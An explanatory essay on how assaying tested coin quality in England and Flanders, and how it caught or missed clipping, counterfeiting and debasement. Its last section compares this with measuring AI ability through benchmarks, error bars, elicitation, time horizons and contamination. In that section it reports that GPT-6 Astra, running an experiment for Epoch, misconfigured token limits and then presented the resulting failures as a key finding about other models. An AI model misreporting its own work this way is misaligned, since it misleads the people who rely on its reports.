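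Newton wrote in his draft on assaying that when he first came to the English Mint, and for many years before, the people who brought in gold had received the benefit of "almost all the remedy". By his figures, the 44½ guineas cut from a pound then contained about 30 grains less fine gold than the proper 5,280, a shortfall of nearly 0.6 per cent. An importer's ounce of standard gold made about £4 0s. 2d. in coin, when the law intended £3 19s. 8¾d. The extra 5¼ pence came from spreading the same gold over more guineas.

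The shortfall was too regular to be chance. Newton says that some guineas, which should have weighed about 129 grains, were two or three grains too heavy and others as much too light. If the typical error was 2½ grains, random variation in 100 pounds of guineas by weight would come to about 170 grains, but about 3,000 grains of gold were missing. Under the terms in Newton's memorial, the master should have owed the king for the missing gold, so either the officials did not collect the debt very strictly or someone was compensating him for it.

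The uneven guineas caused a second loss that weighing a batch could not detect. Goldsmiths were said to pick out the heavy ones and bring them back to be recoined, which earned them the name "Come-again-Guineas". The coinage duty, a public tax, paid for the recoining. If half of 100 guineas were 2½ grains too heavy and half were 2½ grains too light, the batch would weigh exactly what it should, but once a goldsmith had removed the heavy ones, the public would be left with coins nearly 2 per cent light. Newton thought the guineas left in circulation were outside the remedy. He says that under his management the Mint made its coins more equal and the culling stopped. Today's jury, according to the Royal Mint Museum, weighs the sample in bulk and then weighs selected coins singly, which guards against both problems.

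### The gold trial plate of 1707

The rules of 1279 called for a standard coin at the Exchequer for comparison with new coins, and in 1290 officials deposited plates of certified purity there. The plates were later kept in a chamber at Westminster Abbey behind an outer and an inner door, with different officials holding the keys to each. These precautions protected the plates from theft and substitution but could not help if a plate's purity was wrong from the start.

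A plate is useful because the jury can test a piece of it in the same furnace and acid as the coins. If the fire is too hot or the acid too weak, both results should shift by about the same amount, and the difference between them will still be right. Newton agreed that a trial with an accurate plate was the quickest and least prone to error. But the comparison gives only the difference, so if the coins come out worse than the plate, either the coins are below standard or the plate is above it.

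A jury of skilled workmen made the gold plate by melting 11 ounces of fine gold with an ounce of copper and stirring the mixture for 20 or 30 minutes. They then assayed samples from several places to check that it was even. The plate should have been 22 carats, or 916.7 parts per thousand. However, the "fine gold" that refiners sold was usually a quarter of a grain short of 24 carats (a grain here is a quarter of a carat). A jury that took such gold for pure would make a plate nearly a quarter of a grain too coarse. If the jury left the pot on the fire too long, some of the copper would burn off and the plate would be too fine. Losing about 6 per cent of the copper would raise the plate's fineness by five-twelfths of a grain, or 4.3 parts per thousand.

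Newton assayed the gold trial plates and found that the 1660 plate was standard, at about 917 parts per thousand. The 1688 plate was a sixth of a grain too fine, at about 918, and the 1707 plate, made when England and Scotland united, was five-twelfths of a grain too fine, at about 921. He could find no order from the queen or her council for making the 1707 plate, and the indenture then in force was based on the 1688 plate.

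At the last trial before Newton wrote, the jury compared the gold coins with the new trial plate. Newton says the jury also assayed the coins in the ordinary way, and found them fully up to standard and the plate a quarter of a grain better than the coins. The verdict gave only the comparison, reporting the money as a quarter of a grain worse than standard by the trial plate. Anyone who read it would have thought the coins were short of gold, although the jurors' own assay had shown that the plate was finer than standard.

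Newton had an interest in giving this account, because a bad verdict reflected on him as master. His measurement of the plate's error is also a sixth of a grain larger than the jury's, but he allowed a quarter of a grain for error in a single gold assay, so the two results are compatible. Both also found an error in the same direction, and he asked for an easy check in which the jury would assay the coins and the plate separately and report both results.

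To match the 1707 plate, the Mint would have had to add about 25 grains of gold to every pound of coin, roughly a fifth of the gold in one guinea. Newton seems to have found a cheaper way, which was to leave out a little copper, making the coins purer and very slightly lighter. He wrote that the guineas now held the right amount of gold but each lacked about a third of a grain of copper, because the trial plates were too fine. Across a pound of guineas, the missing copper came to 15 grains, or just over a quarter of one per cent of the weight. This almost exactly matches the quarter of a grain in fineness that the jury had complained about.

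Newton's larger objection concerned control of the standard. By law, the ordinary assay defined the standard, and the plate was only a copy made for convenience. If the jury compared coins with a faulty plate and didn't report the fault, the Mint would have to follow the plate. The goldsmiths could then "alter the standard without controll" whenever they made a new one. Newton thought the jury should report any error it found, so that the council could either let the master allow for it or order another plate. The goldsmiths were complaining that an ounce of their gold no longer made £4, and a plate that was too fine could only reduce what people received for gold they brought to the Mint. Newton advised that any error in a plate should make it slightly too coarse, which he believed foreign governments preferred.

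The goldsmiths still provide the jury that tests the coins, but they no longer make the metal plates the coins are tested against. According to the Royal Mint Museum, the National Weights & Measures Laboratory now makes them.

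## Clipping, counterfeiting and debasement: what assaying caught and missed

The coins in the pyx were new, but others from the same batch might circulate for decades, and anyone who held one could cut silver from its edge. The jury's verdict did nothing to prevent this. It also didn't apply to counterfeits, and it didn't protect the public when the crown itself decided to put less silver in its money.

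### Clipping

Clippers sold the metal they cut from a coin's edge and spent the coin at face value. Clipping left the fineness unchanged, so people had to weigh coins to detect it.

Even weighing a single coin was inconclusive, because new coins varied so much in weight. Munro (2012), in *The Technology and Economics of Coinage Debasements*, describes how mint workers cut blanks from sheet silver, hammered each one between two dies, and trimmed it with shears until it was roughly round. Under Edward I, a single penny could be about 6 per cent above or below the standard weight, so the heaviest honest pennies weighed 23.5 grains. A clipper could remove 2.6 grains from one of these, or 11 per cent of the silver, and it would still weigh as much as the lightest honest penny. Honest coins also had ragged edges, which made a fresh cut hard to see.

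*The Coinages and Monetary Policies of Henry VIII (r. 1509-1547)* (Munro, 2010) quotes a 1504 statute in which Parliament complained that clipping, counterfeiting and imported Irish coins had damaged the silver coinage so badly that people argued every day over which coins to take. Parliament ordered everyone to accept silver coins at face value, even cracked ones, unless they were clipped or had otherwise lost more metal than through "reasonable" wear, so shopkeepers still had to judge how much wear was reasonable.

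Munro estimates that by 1526 English silver coins had lost, on average, well over 10 per cent of their silver. That November the crown cut the weight of new pennies by a ninth and left their fineness at 925. He calls this a defensive debasement, because the mint kept only 2.22 per cent of the silver it coined and the cut mainly brought the weight of new coins closer to that of worn ones. If the new coins had been much heavier than the old, people would have hoarded them or melted them down.

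Some clippers were experts in testing coins. Dutu's *Moneychangers, Private Information and Gresham's Law in Late Medieval Europe* mentions Raoul Bricheteau, a goldsmith in Poitiers whom a court prosecuted in 1476 for clipping gold crowns. The court found that he clipped coins habitually, but still gave him the documents he needed to work as a moneychanger.

Marking the edge was a better defence against clipping. From the 1660s the English mint made silver coins by machine, which gave them a regular shape, and put lettering or fine grooves around the edge. A clipper could not cut the edge without removing part of the mark, so anyone could spot a clipped coin without a balance. Edge marks were less useful against "sweating", shaking coins together in a bag and collecting the dust, because this wore down the whole surface gradually.

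The older hammered coins had no such protection and remained in use. People spent those and kept or melted the heavier machine-made ones. Lowndes reported in 1695 that £57,200 of silver money received at the Exchequer weighed about 113,800 ounces. At 62 shillings to the troy pound it should have weighed about 221,400, so nearly half the silver was missing. The government began recoining the old money the next year. The mint could have passed every trial of its new coins while the old ones were losing silver.

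### The Flemish nobles of 1388

A fire assay would expose most counterfeits, even well-plated ones. Imitations with nearly the right amount of precious metal were much harder to detect.

The English gold noble circulated widely on the Continent. In March 1388 the financial officials of Philip the Bold, Duke of Burgundy and Count of Flanders, advised him to strike nobles to the English standard. He ordered the coinage on 1 October, according to CoinVarieties' online catalogue entry *Flanders (1388-1404) noble Fr-169*. Bignon and Dutu (2014), in *Coin Assaying and Commodity Money*, report that the first issues matched the English coin in weight and alloy, but that the Flemish authorities soon lowered the fineness. Moneyness (2022), summarising Munro, describes the imitations as lighter and less fine, and does not mention a better first issue. The officials' advice in March fits Bignon and Dutu's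 account.

If the first Flemish nobles were as good as the English ones, anyone who mistook one for an English noble lost no gold. The danger was in trusting later Flemish nobles because an early one had passed an assay. An assay measured the gold in one coin, and the duke could change the alloy without changing the design.

Merchants supplied the gold because they could profit from it. Moneyness gives Munro's figures for a marc of gold, about 245 grams. A merchant who took it to the mint in Bruges received 31.163 Flemish nobles, while the London mint would have turned it into 30.951 English ones. The gain was 0.7 per cent, or about 21 extra nobles on 100 marcs, provided that people accepted the Flemish coins as English.

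*The Maze of Medieval Mint Metrology in Flanders, France and England* (Munro, 1998) explains that the duke's nobles had to be good enough to fool everyone except experts with accurate scales, but contain little enough gold to give both the merchants and him a profit. A touchstone would usually have missed a shortfall in fineness of, say, 7 parts per thousand. A careful fire assay could have detected it, but only by cutting up or melting a coin worth 80 pence.

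An imitation could also circulate openly. Dutu recounts that between 1184 and 1210 the Roman Senate struck a copy of the penny of Provins, a town in Champagne, with slightly under 4 per cent less intrinsic value. Everyone knew about the difference and no law fixed the exchange rate, so traders priced the two coins separately. By 1190 they were exchanging three Roman pennies for two from Provins, a discount of a third, which is far more than the missing metal can explain. Dutu attributes the eventual disappearance of the better penny to speculation, and perhaps traders also doubted that the Senate would keep its coin at the same standard.

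### The English debasement of 1542 to 1551

Debasement is harder to call fraud, because the issuer has the legal right to set the standard. Henry VIII debased the coinage to pay for wars with France and Scotland, and the government of his son Edward VI continued the practice. The table shows the main steps, using figures Munro compiled from the mint's contracts. The last column combines weight and fineness.

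| Date | Fineness (parts per 1,000) | Pence struck from a troy pound | Silver per penny (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1526 | 925 | 540 | 0.639 |
| May 1542 | 771 | 576 | 0.499 |
| May 1544 | 750 | 576 | 0.486 |
| March 1545 | 500 | 576 | 0.324 |
| April 1546 | 333 | 576 | 0.216 |
| January 1549 | 667 | 1,152 | 0.216 |
| April 1549 | 500 | 864 | 0.216 |
| February 1550 | 333 | 576 | 0.216 |
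| July 1550 | 500 | 864 | 0.216 |
| April 1551 | 250 | 864 | 0.108 |
| October 1551 | 921 | 720 | 0.477 |

By April 1551 a new penny contained about a sixth of the silver in one made before 1542. In January 1549 the mint had doubled the fineness of its coins and halved their weight, so a penny's worth of coin held exactly as much silver as before. An assayer who tested only fineness would have thought the money had greatly improved.

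Historians disagree about the fineness in 1542 because the contract was ambiguous. It required ten ounces of sterling silver and two ounces of alloy in every pound, but described this as two ounces more alloy than sterling money contained. Ten ounces of sterling hold 9¼ ounces of pure silver, which gives a fineness of 771. On the second description, the two ounces are added to the 18 pennyweight of copper already in sterling, which leaves only 9 ounces 2 pennyweight of silver, or 758. The historian Christopher Challis, whom Munro cites, suggests that officials may have worded the contract this way to disguise the extent of the debasement. Munro prefers 771, because the lower figure would mean that the mint reduced the price it paid for pure silver in 1544, when it needed to attract more. The two readings differ by 12½ parts per thousand, about six times the error that Newton thought a silver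 assay seldom exceeded, so an assay could measure the silver in a coin much more precisely than the contract specified it.

Under its usual rules, the Trial of the Pyx could not have condemned the debasement, because it enforced the mint master's contract with the crown, and the crown had changed the contract. *Sovereign Counterfeits* (1996), a study of the ceremony, describes it as a yearly test of whether coins met the "current standards set by the crown", and says that the Tudor monarchs let it go ahead without attending. This is a general account of Tudor practice and does not establish which trials took place between 1542 and 1551. After April 1546 the standard was four ounces of silver in twelve, so a jury that found the coins to be 333 fine would have had to report that the master had met it. If he had made sterling pennies, the jury would have found them far above the standard.

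The crown profited greatly from debasement. The mint's charge rose from 2.22 per cent of the silver coined in 1526 to 16.67 per cent in 1542, and passed 60 per cent within a few years. Munro, using Challis's estimates, puts the total profit from July 1542 to Michaelmas 1551 at about £1,285,000, including the Irish mints. Taxes brought in about £976,000 between 1544 and 1551.

### Assays that nobody published

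Any competent goldsmith could have discovered that a penny of 1546 was two thirds copper, but it was harder to find out what it should have contained. Volckart (2017) says in *Premodern Debasement* that governments might publish the price they paid for silver, but most kept the value of the coins they made from it secret. Rulers in the Holy Roman Empire did publish their standards, but by the end of the sixteenth century only about one person in 20 in its German-speaking parts could read and understand such a law. Dutu describes similar secrecy in the late Middle Ages, when a ruler sent the decree on weight and fineness only to the mint master and publicly announced only the coin's face value. If the ruler was debasing the coin unofficially, the master had to promise not to tell anyone.

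A goldsmith who didn't know the legal standard could still compare a new coin with an old one, but talking about the result might be dangerous. *Currency, conversation, and control*, a history of how people discussed money in mid-Tudor England, explains that the authorities could treat criticism of the coinage as sedition or even treason. In the 1552 edition of his arithmetic textbook, the mathematician Robert Recorde, who worked for the mint, blamed changes in the coinage for confusion in the laws. He wrote that he had more to say about standards and other "mysteries" of the mint, but would not publish it without the king's approval.

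News of a debasement could spread slowly even after a test, as it did in Prussia. Albert of Brandenburg, Prussia's ruler and Grandmaster of the Teutonic Order, fought a war against Poland with mercenaries and paid them in debased coin. Volckart relates that the bishop of Warmia, a neighbouring ruler, grew suspicious, had the money tested early in 1521 and told the city council of Königsberg. The councillors complained to Albert but said they could not tell the townspeople because it would cause an uproar. The mercenaries apparently discovered the debasement only when they disbanded in April and nobody would take their coins. Some people in Danzig then bought the coins at half their face value, believing them a bargain, until they too learned how little silver they contained.

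### The debasement puzzle

The crown could debase only the silver that reached the mint, so it needed people to bring silver in, and they did. Volckart cites an estimate that the Tower mint's output rose ninefold between 1542 and 1546. Rolnick, Velde and Weber found such surges puzzling because their evidence suggested that traders often valued coins by their metal content.

Suppose someone took 1,000 unworn pennies of the 1526 standard, containing 639 grams of silver, to the mint in 1544. At the price Munro gives, £2.619 for a troy pound of pure silver, the mint would have paid about 1,077 new pennies, containing 523 grams. The customer would have left with 77 more pennies but 116 grams less silver. This was a profit of nearly 8 per cent if shops took old and new pennies alike, but a loss of 18 per cent if they priced coins by silver content, in which case nobody who understood the terms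 would have agreed to the exchange.

Munro argues that people nearly always took silver coins by count. He points out in his 2012 paper that the Flemish penny, the groot, held 3.794 grams of silver in 1300 and only 0.850 in 1418, and that people went on treating it as a penny. But this proves little, because sellers could have kept the name and raised their prices as the silver content fell, which would have amounted to valuing the coin by its metal.

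Munro's evidence on prices is more useful. The face value of the coins struck from a given amount of silver in Flanders rose by 151.5 per cent between 1384 and 1482, while consumer prices rose by only 60.7 per cent between 1386 and 1484. Merchants who spent their new coins quickly could therefore have gained, although much besides the coinage affects prices over a century. Munro also notes that English prices rose by just 3.38 per cent in the two years after the debasement of 1542. But according to The Freelance History Writer, a popular history blog, the crown kept the 1542 contract secret and struck debased coins for two years before putting any into circulation. If that is right, the new coins could hardly have raised prices by 1544.

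*Commodity Money Inflation* (Sussman and Zeira, 2002) offers an explanation that fits evidence on both sides, in which the same person could value coins by count in the market and by metal at the mint. It studies France between 1350 and 1436, when the crown debased its coins repeatedly. Experts charged for their opinions, so people did not buy one before every purchase, and coins passed by count in the market. After a debasement, though, it was worth paying an expert once to sort through a whole stock of coins and pick out those worth taking to the mint. Most of the reminting took place in the first few days after each debasement, which suggests that people with silver to sell learned the new terms quickly.

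Some people knew that a coin was bad and had to take it anyway. Volckart mentions that workers in the Saxon mining town of Freiberg, where knowledge of metals was probably common, repeatedly protested in the mid-fifteenth century at being paid in debased coin. An assay could confirm that the coin was debased, but the workers still had to accept it because they needed their wages.

### Who pays for a certificate

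Bignon and Dutu built a mathematical model of a market with good and bad coins. Each buyer holds one coin and knows which kind it is, but a seller can recognise it only some of the time. Before looking for a seller, the buyer can pay for an assay that proves the coin's quality.

Only a buyer with a good coin would pay to have it certified. A buyer with a bad coin benefits when sellers can't tell the difference, because they may give more for it than it is worth. Sellers won't pay for certification either, because in the model buyers have all the bargaining power and keep the whole gain from a sale. But if every good coin comes with a certificate, sellers can infer that a coin without one is bad, even though no one has tested it.

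Whether certificates make people better off depends on how people traded before. If sellers offered so little for coins they couldn't recognise that holders of good coins preferred to keep them, certificates raise total welfare. They make extra sales possible, and they don't harm people with bad coins, because sellers had already assumed that any unfamiliar coin on offer was bad.

But assay certificates can leave buyers worse off on average if good and bad coins have been passing at the same price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coin known to be good buys 16 loaves, one known to be bad buys 4, and half the coins are good. A baker who can't tell them apart gives 10 loaves for either. Suppose also that a buyer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of loaves, so that each extra loaf matters less than the one before. Without certificates, every buyer's satisfaction is √10, or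 about 3.16. With them, it is 4 for half the buyers and 2 for the other half, an average of 3, even before anyone has paid the assayer. Bakers supply an average of 10 loaves per customer in both cases, but with certificates the holders of bad coins lose more satisfaction than the holders of good coins gain.

Even so, each holder of a good coin may have reason to buy a certificate, especially if others do and bakers have begun to treat uncertified coins as bad. Everyone can end up paying for assays when the market would be better off without them. Bignon and Dutu suggest that historical restrictions on assaying may therefore have increased welfare.

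That conclusion depends on two assumptions that are open to dispute. The calculation gives a counterfeiter's satisfaction the same weight as anyone else's. It also holds the number of bad coins fixed, so it leaves out deterrence, which seems to be one of the best reasons for assaying.

A second version of the model drops the fixed number and lets people clip their own coins. If everyone would otherwise clip, welfare rises when certification leads them to keep their coins whole. But certification lowers welfare if it replaces a mixture of clipped and whole coins, for the same reason as in the example of the loaves.

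Bignon and Dutu cite historians' estimates that an assay cost between 0.3 and 1 per cent of a transaction. Their model predicts that people would have certified most good coins at that price, so they infer that something must have restricted assaying. A simpler possibility is that small payments went untested because a percentage fee on them was too small to be practical. A fee of 1 per cent is plausible on a bag of gold, but on a single penny it would be a hundredth of a penny.

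Certification also fails to stop some of the clipping in the model. One motive for clipping is to pass off a short coin as a full one, and this disappears once buyers can prove that their coins are whole. Owners may also clip a coin because it is worth too much for what they want to buy. This happens in the model because nobody can carry more than one coin or get change, but small change was also scarce in the Middle Ages, and people cut pennies into halves and quarters to make it. They weren't trying to deceive anyone about the silver content, so they would have kept cutting pennies until the mint issued smaller coins, even if an assayer had certified every piece.

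## Testing what a sealed AI model can do

Anyone who could pay a goldsmith could find out how much silver a penny held. To learn how good a sealed model is at programming, an outsider has to set it tasks, decide which answers are right, and infer from the total how well it would do on untested tasks.

### One evaluation, step by step

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used evaluation, consists of 500 programming tasks based on bugs that people reported and fixed in open-source software. For each task, the tester gives the model the bug report, a copy of the software from before the fix, and a prompt to repair the bug. A chat model produces only text, so the tester also supplies tools through a program that runs any commands in the model's output and adds the results to the text before the model continues. This lets the model open files, change them and test the result. The tester also limits how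 many tokens the model may use.

When the model stops or reaches the limit, the tester runs automatic checks that the model has not seen. The task scores one if the checks that failed because of the bug now pass and the ones that passed before still pass. Otherwise it scores zero.

The computer picks each token partly by chance, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model always solves 300 of the 500 tasks and has an even chance of solving each of the other 200. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 400, or 80 per cent. If the tester allows five attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is almost 99 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but only the first describes the results for a user who asks once and can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

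### The error bar on 80 per cent

The rule for the weight of a batch of coins also gives the error in a score. If a model solves a share *p* of similar tasks, the average squared error of one task's score is *p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.8 this is 0.16, so the typical error on one task is 0.4. Over 500 independent tasks, the typical error in the total is 0.4 × √500, or about 9 tasks. That is 1.8 percentage points, which is the standard error of the score. The true figure will lie within two standard errors of the score about 95 per cent of the time, so a score of 80 per cent is consistent with a true figure from about 76½ to 83½ per cent.

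The calculation treats the 500 tasks as a random sample of a larger collection. At the Exchequer, a teller mixed the sheriff's coins before anyone drew a sample. Nobody can do the same for programming, because no collection contains every programming task. Someone happened to find these 500 and could score them automatically, and the error bar doesn't account for how that selection affected the result.

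Tasks are often related, as coins from the same melting pot were. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 pieces of software, ten from each, and the correlation between results on the same software is 0.2. The average squared error of the total is then 2.8 times (1 + 9 × 0.2) what it would be if the tasks were independent, and the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 3.

Repeating the evaluation removes only part of the error. For the model with 300 certain tasks and 200 even chances, the luck of each attempt contributes 0.10 of the 0.16 variance, and the choice of tasks contributes 0.06. Averaging ten attempts per task cuts the first part to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. The standard error falls to 1.2 points, and unlimited attempts would lower it only to 1.1.

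When two models take the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can measure the difference between them more precisely than treating their scores as independent. Suppose one model solves 400 of 500 tasks and the other solves 380. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference of 4 points has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could well be luck. But if the results differ on only 80 tasks, of which the first model solved 50 and the second 30, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, because the tasks that both solved or both failed contribute nothing to the difference. Luck is then a much less likely explanation. Outsiders can't make this comparison if a developer publishes only the total.

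### A score shows what the tester brought out

A silver assayer can see when the assay is finished, because the bead brightens once the last of the lead has gone. Elicitation has no such signal, so a tester who has tried six prompts can't know whether a seventh would have raised the score.

*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of a model it released that February, compares two ways of running the model on 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With a simple set of tools, the model scored 63.7 per cent. Anthropic then had it write several solutions to each task, threw out those that broke checks already present in the software, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The score rose to 70.3 per cent, or about 32 more tasks, without any change to the model's parameters. The extra computing cost money, and a customer who paid for only one attempt would not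 have seen the higher score.

A poor setup can do more damage than that. The research group Epoch AI had models attempt pieces of its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one attempt, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and the write-up presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Suppose a fault like this made 22 per cent of a model's runs fail at random. A model that would otherwise have solved 80 per cent of its tasks would score about 62 per cent, and a reader who saw only the score could not detect the fault.

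For these reasons a score is usually a lower bound on ability. A model that fails to repair a bug may have lacked the ability, but it may also have lacked the right tools or enough tokens. Even the lower bound depends on sound scoring. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows 73 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80 per cent on average. Automatic checks may also accept a wrong repair or reject a correct one. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight evaluations in October 2026, verified one and judged three flawed. It could not reach a verdict on the other four because they came with too little information.

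A lower bound on a model's ability can support a label's claim that the model can do a task, but can't on its own support a claim that it can't. A good score on sound tasks supports a developer's claim that a model can do accountancy. But if the developer claims that the model cannot help someone attack a power station, a low score supports this only as far as the tester tried hard to get a high one. The second kind of claim matters more for safety, and outsiders are badly placed to test it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) sort access into levels, from sending questions and reading answers, through seeing some of the model's internal numbers, to full access. They found that most outside assessments took place at the lowest level. At that level, a tester can improve the prompts and tools but can't train the model further, which is often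 the most powerful way to draw out its abilities.

### No common unit of ability

Assayers in London and Paris measured fineness in different units, but merchants could convert between them because both described the share of precious metal. Scores on two different AI evaluations can't be converted this way. Even scores on the same evaluation may not be comparable, because developers choose their own test conditions. For about a year, starting with its o3-mini model in early 2025, OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four attempts. Anthropic went from 489 tasks to the full 500, and the number of attempts it averaged went from 5 to 25 and back to 5. Google averaged ten attempts for Gemini 3. Because of the missing tasks alone, a model that solves 80 per cent of the 477 might score anywhere from 76 to 81 per cent on all 500. Newton insisted on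 exactly two acid baths so that assayers could compare their results, but AI developers have not agreed on a similar standard for their tests.

Epoch tries to put many evaluations on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, though Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering alone. The newsletter by Mantell and Stewart puts Fable 5.1 at 166. Epoch presumably recalculated the index as new results came in, but the two-point change is as large as the lead that Lee reported.

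A combined score also depends on how much each subject counts. If one model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another scores 75 and 80, the second wins by 77.5 to 75 when the subjects count equally. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent, the first wins by 81 to 76.5. A gold coin that also contains silver raises a similar question, but there the market price of each metal determines how much it counts.

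Epoch's work tasks suggest how much such an index can miss. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had people grade the results against Epoch's standard for its own employees. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the work tasks.

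| Measure | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Index, all subjects (Lee) | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Fable 5.1: 164 |
| Index, software engineering (Lee) | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | Fable 5.1: 167 |
| Epoch's work tasks, October (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.1: 65% |
| Epoch's work tasks, November (Hong) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% |

The 17-point gap is uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks. If November's had about as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of, say, 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be a little over two standard errors, which is decent evidence of a real difference but leaves its size very uncertain. The tasks were also all Epoch's own work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model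 Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, an evaluation with 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, though they called the model bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expected the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. A buyer choosing a model for chip design could have good reason to ignore a ranking based on research reports, and vice versa.

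A percentage of the employee standard isn't a natural unit either. Hong and colleagues warn that a model scoring 65 per cent isn't necessarily 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had handed it in. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether a rise from 60 to 70 is as large as one from 80 to 90.

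### Measuring ability in hours

The best-known attempt at a common unit comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers timed people on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated that the leading models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

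The calculation fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the time a human needs for the task doubles. Suppose the factor is 1.8 and a model has even odds on tasks that take a human one hour. On two-hour tasks its odds are 1 to 1.8, or 36 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 12 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore an hour or 12 minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed. Many users need a success rate closer to 99 per cent, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would take many more tasks. A model that fails one task in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row, so even a perfect run of 300 would barely establish a 99 per cent success rate.

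In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty, and found that it doesn't. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with little improvement, but it must improve much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold gain.

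The human times work somewhat like the goldsmiths' trial plate, and an error in them shifts every result. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that also counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rate of progress changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, measured growth from 1 hour to 16 is really growth from 2.3 hours to 37, but both are four doublings. In the same way, the trial plate of 1707 was too fine, but assayers could still use it to tell whether one year's coins were better than the previous year's.

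As models improve, fewer test tasks remain that they fail, so the measurement becomes less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 hours to 66. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, whereas Newton expected two assays of the same silver to agree within a few parts in a thousand. The AI evaluation had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human time for many of them instead of measuring it.

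METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. They also describe these capabilities in their full title as "getting harder to measure". Their update included work that takes judgement as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to grade, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Grades for the best models still rose over a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". These grades show improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

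The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at a similar rate. Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, and scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons projected from evaluations with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work, and puts the projections 33 and 41 times too high at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam estimated the projected horizons from Epoch's index instead of measuring them directly. That conversion may account for some of the gap, but a factor of 33 seems too large for it to explain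 entirely. Newsroom America mentions a similar finding by OpenAI, whose models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's easier, more checkable ones.

### Answers that were already in the training data

Unlike a coin in an assay, an AI model can do well on a test because its training included the same or similar tasks. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many evaluation tasks appear with their solutions, so a model may produce a solution it has in effect memorised. Developers may also train a model on tasks that closely resemble an evaluation, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. This can raise the model's score without improving its work on anything else.

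Many tasks can leak without making the score look strange. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks leaked and the model solves all of them, along with 75 per cent of the other 400. It then solves 400 of the 500 and scores 80 per cent, 5 points higher than its score on the tasks that did not leak.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam looked for signs of this in SWE-bench Verified. They gave models only the text of each bug report and asked which file contained the bug. The best models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time, but at most 53 per cent of the time on bug reports from software that SWE-bench doesn't use. The 23-point difference suggests that the models had memorised something about the familiar software, though not necessarily the repairs. A programmer who knew a popular piece of software well might do the same. Because the test measures skill at finding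 files, subtracting 23 points from a model's score for fixing bugs wouldn't reliably correct for memorisation.

Writing new tasks is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned about a thousand new problems to match GSM8k, an older public set. They checked that people found the two sets about equally hard and that the solutions took similar numbers of steps. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Without the matching, the lower scores might have meant only that the new problems were harder.

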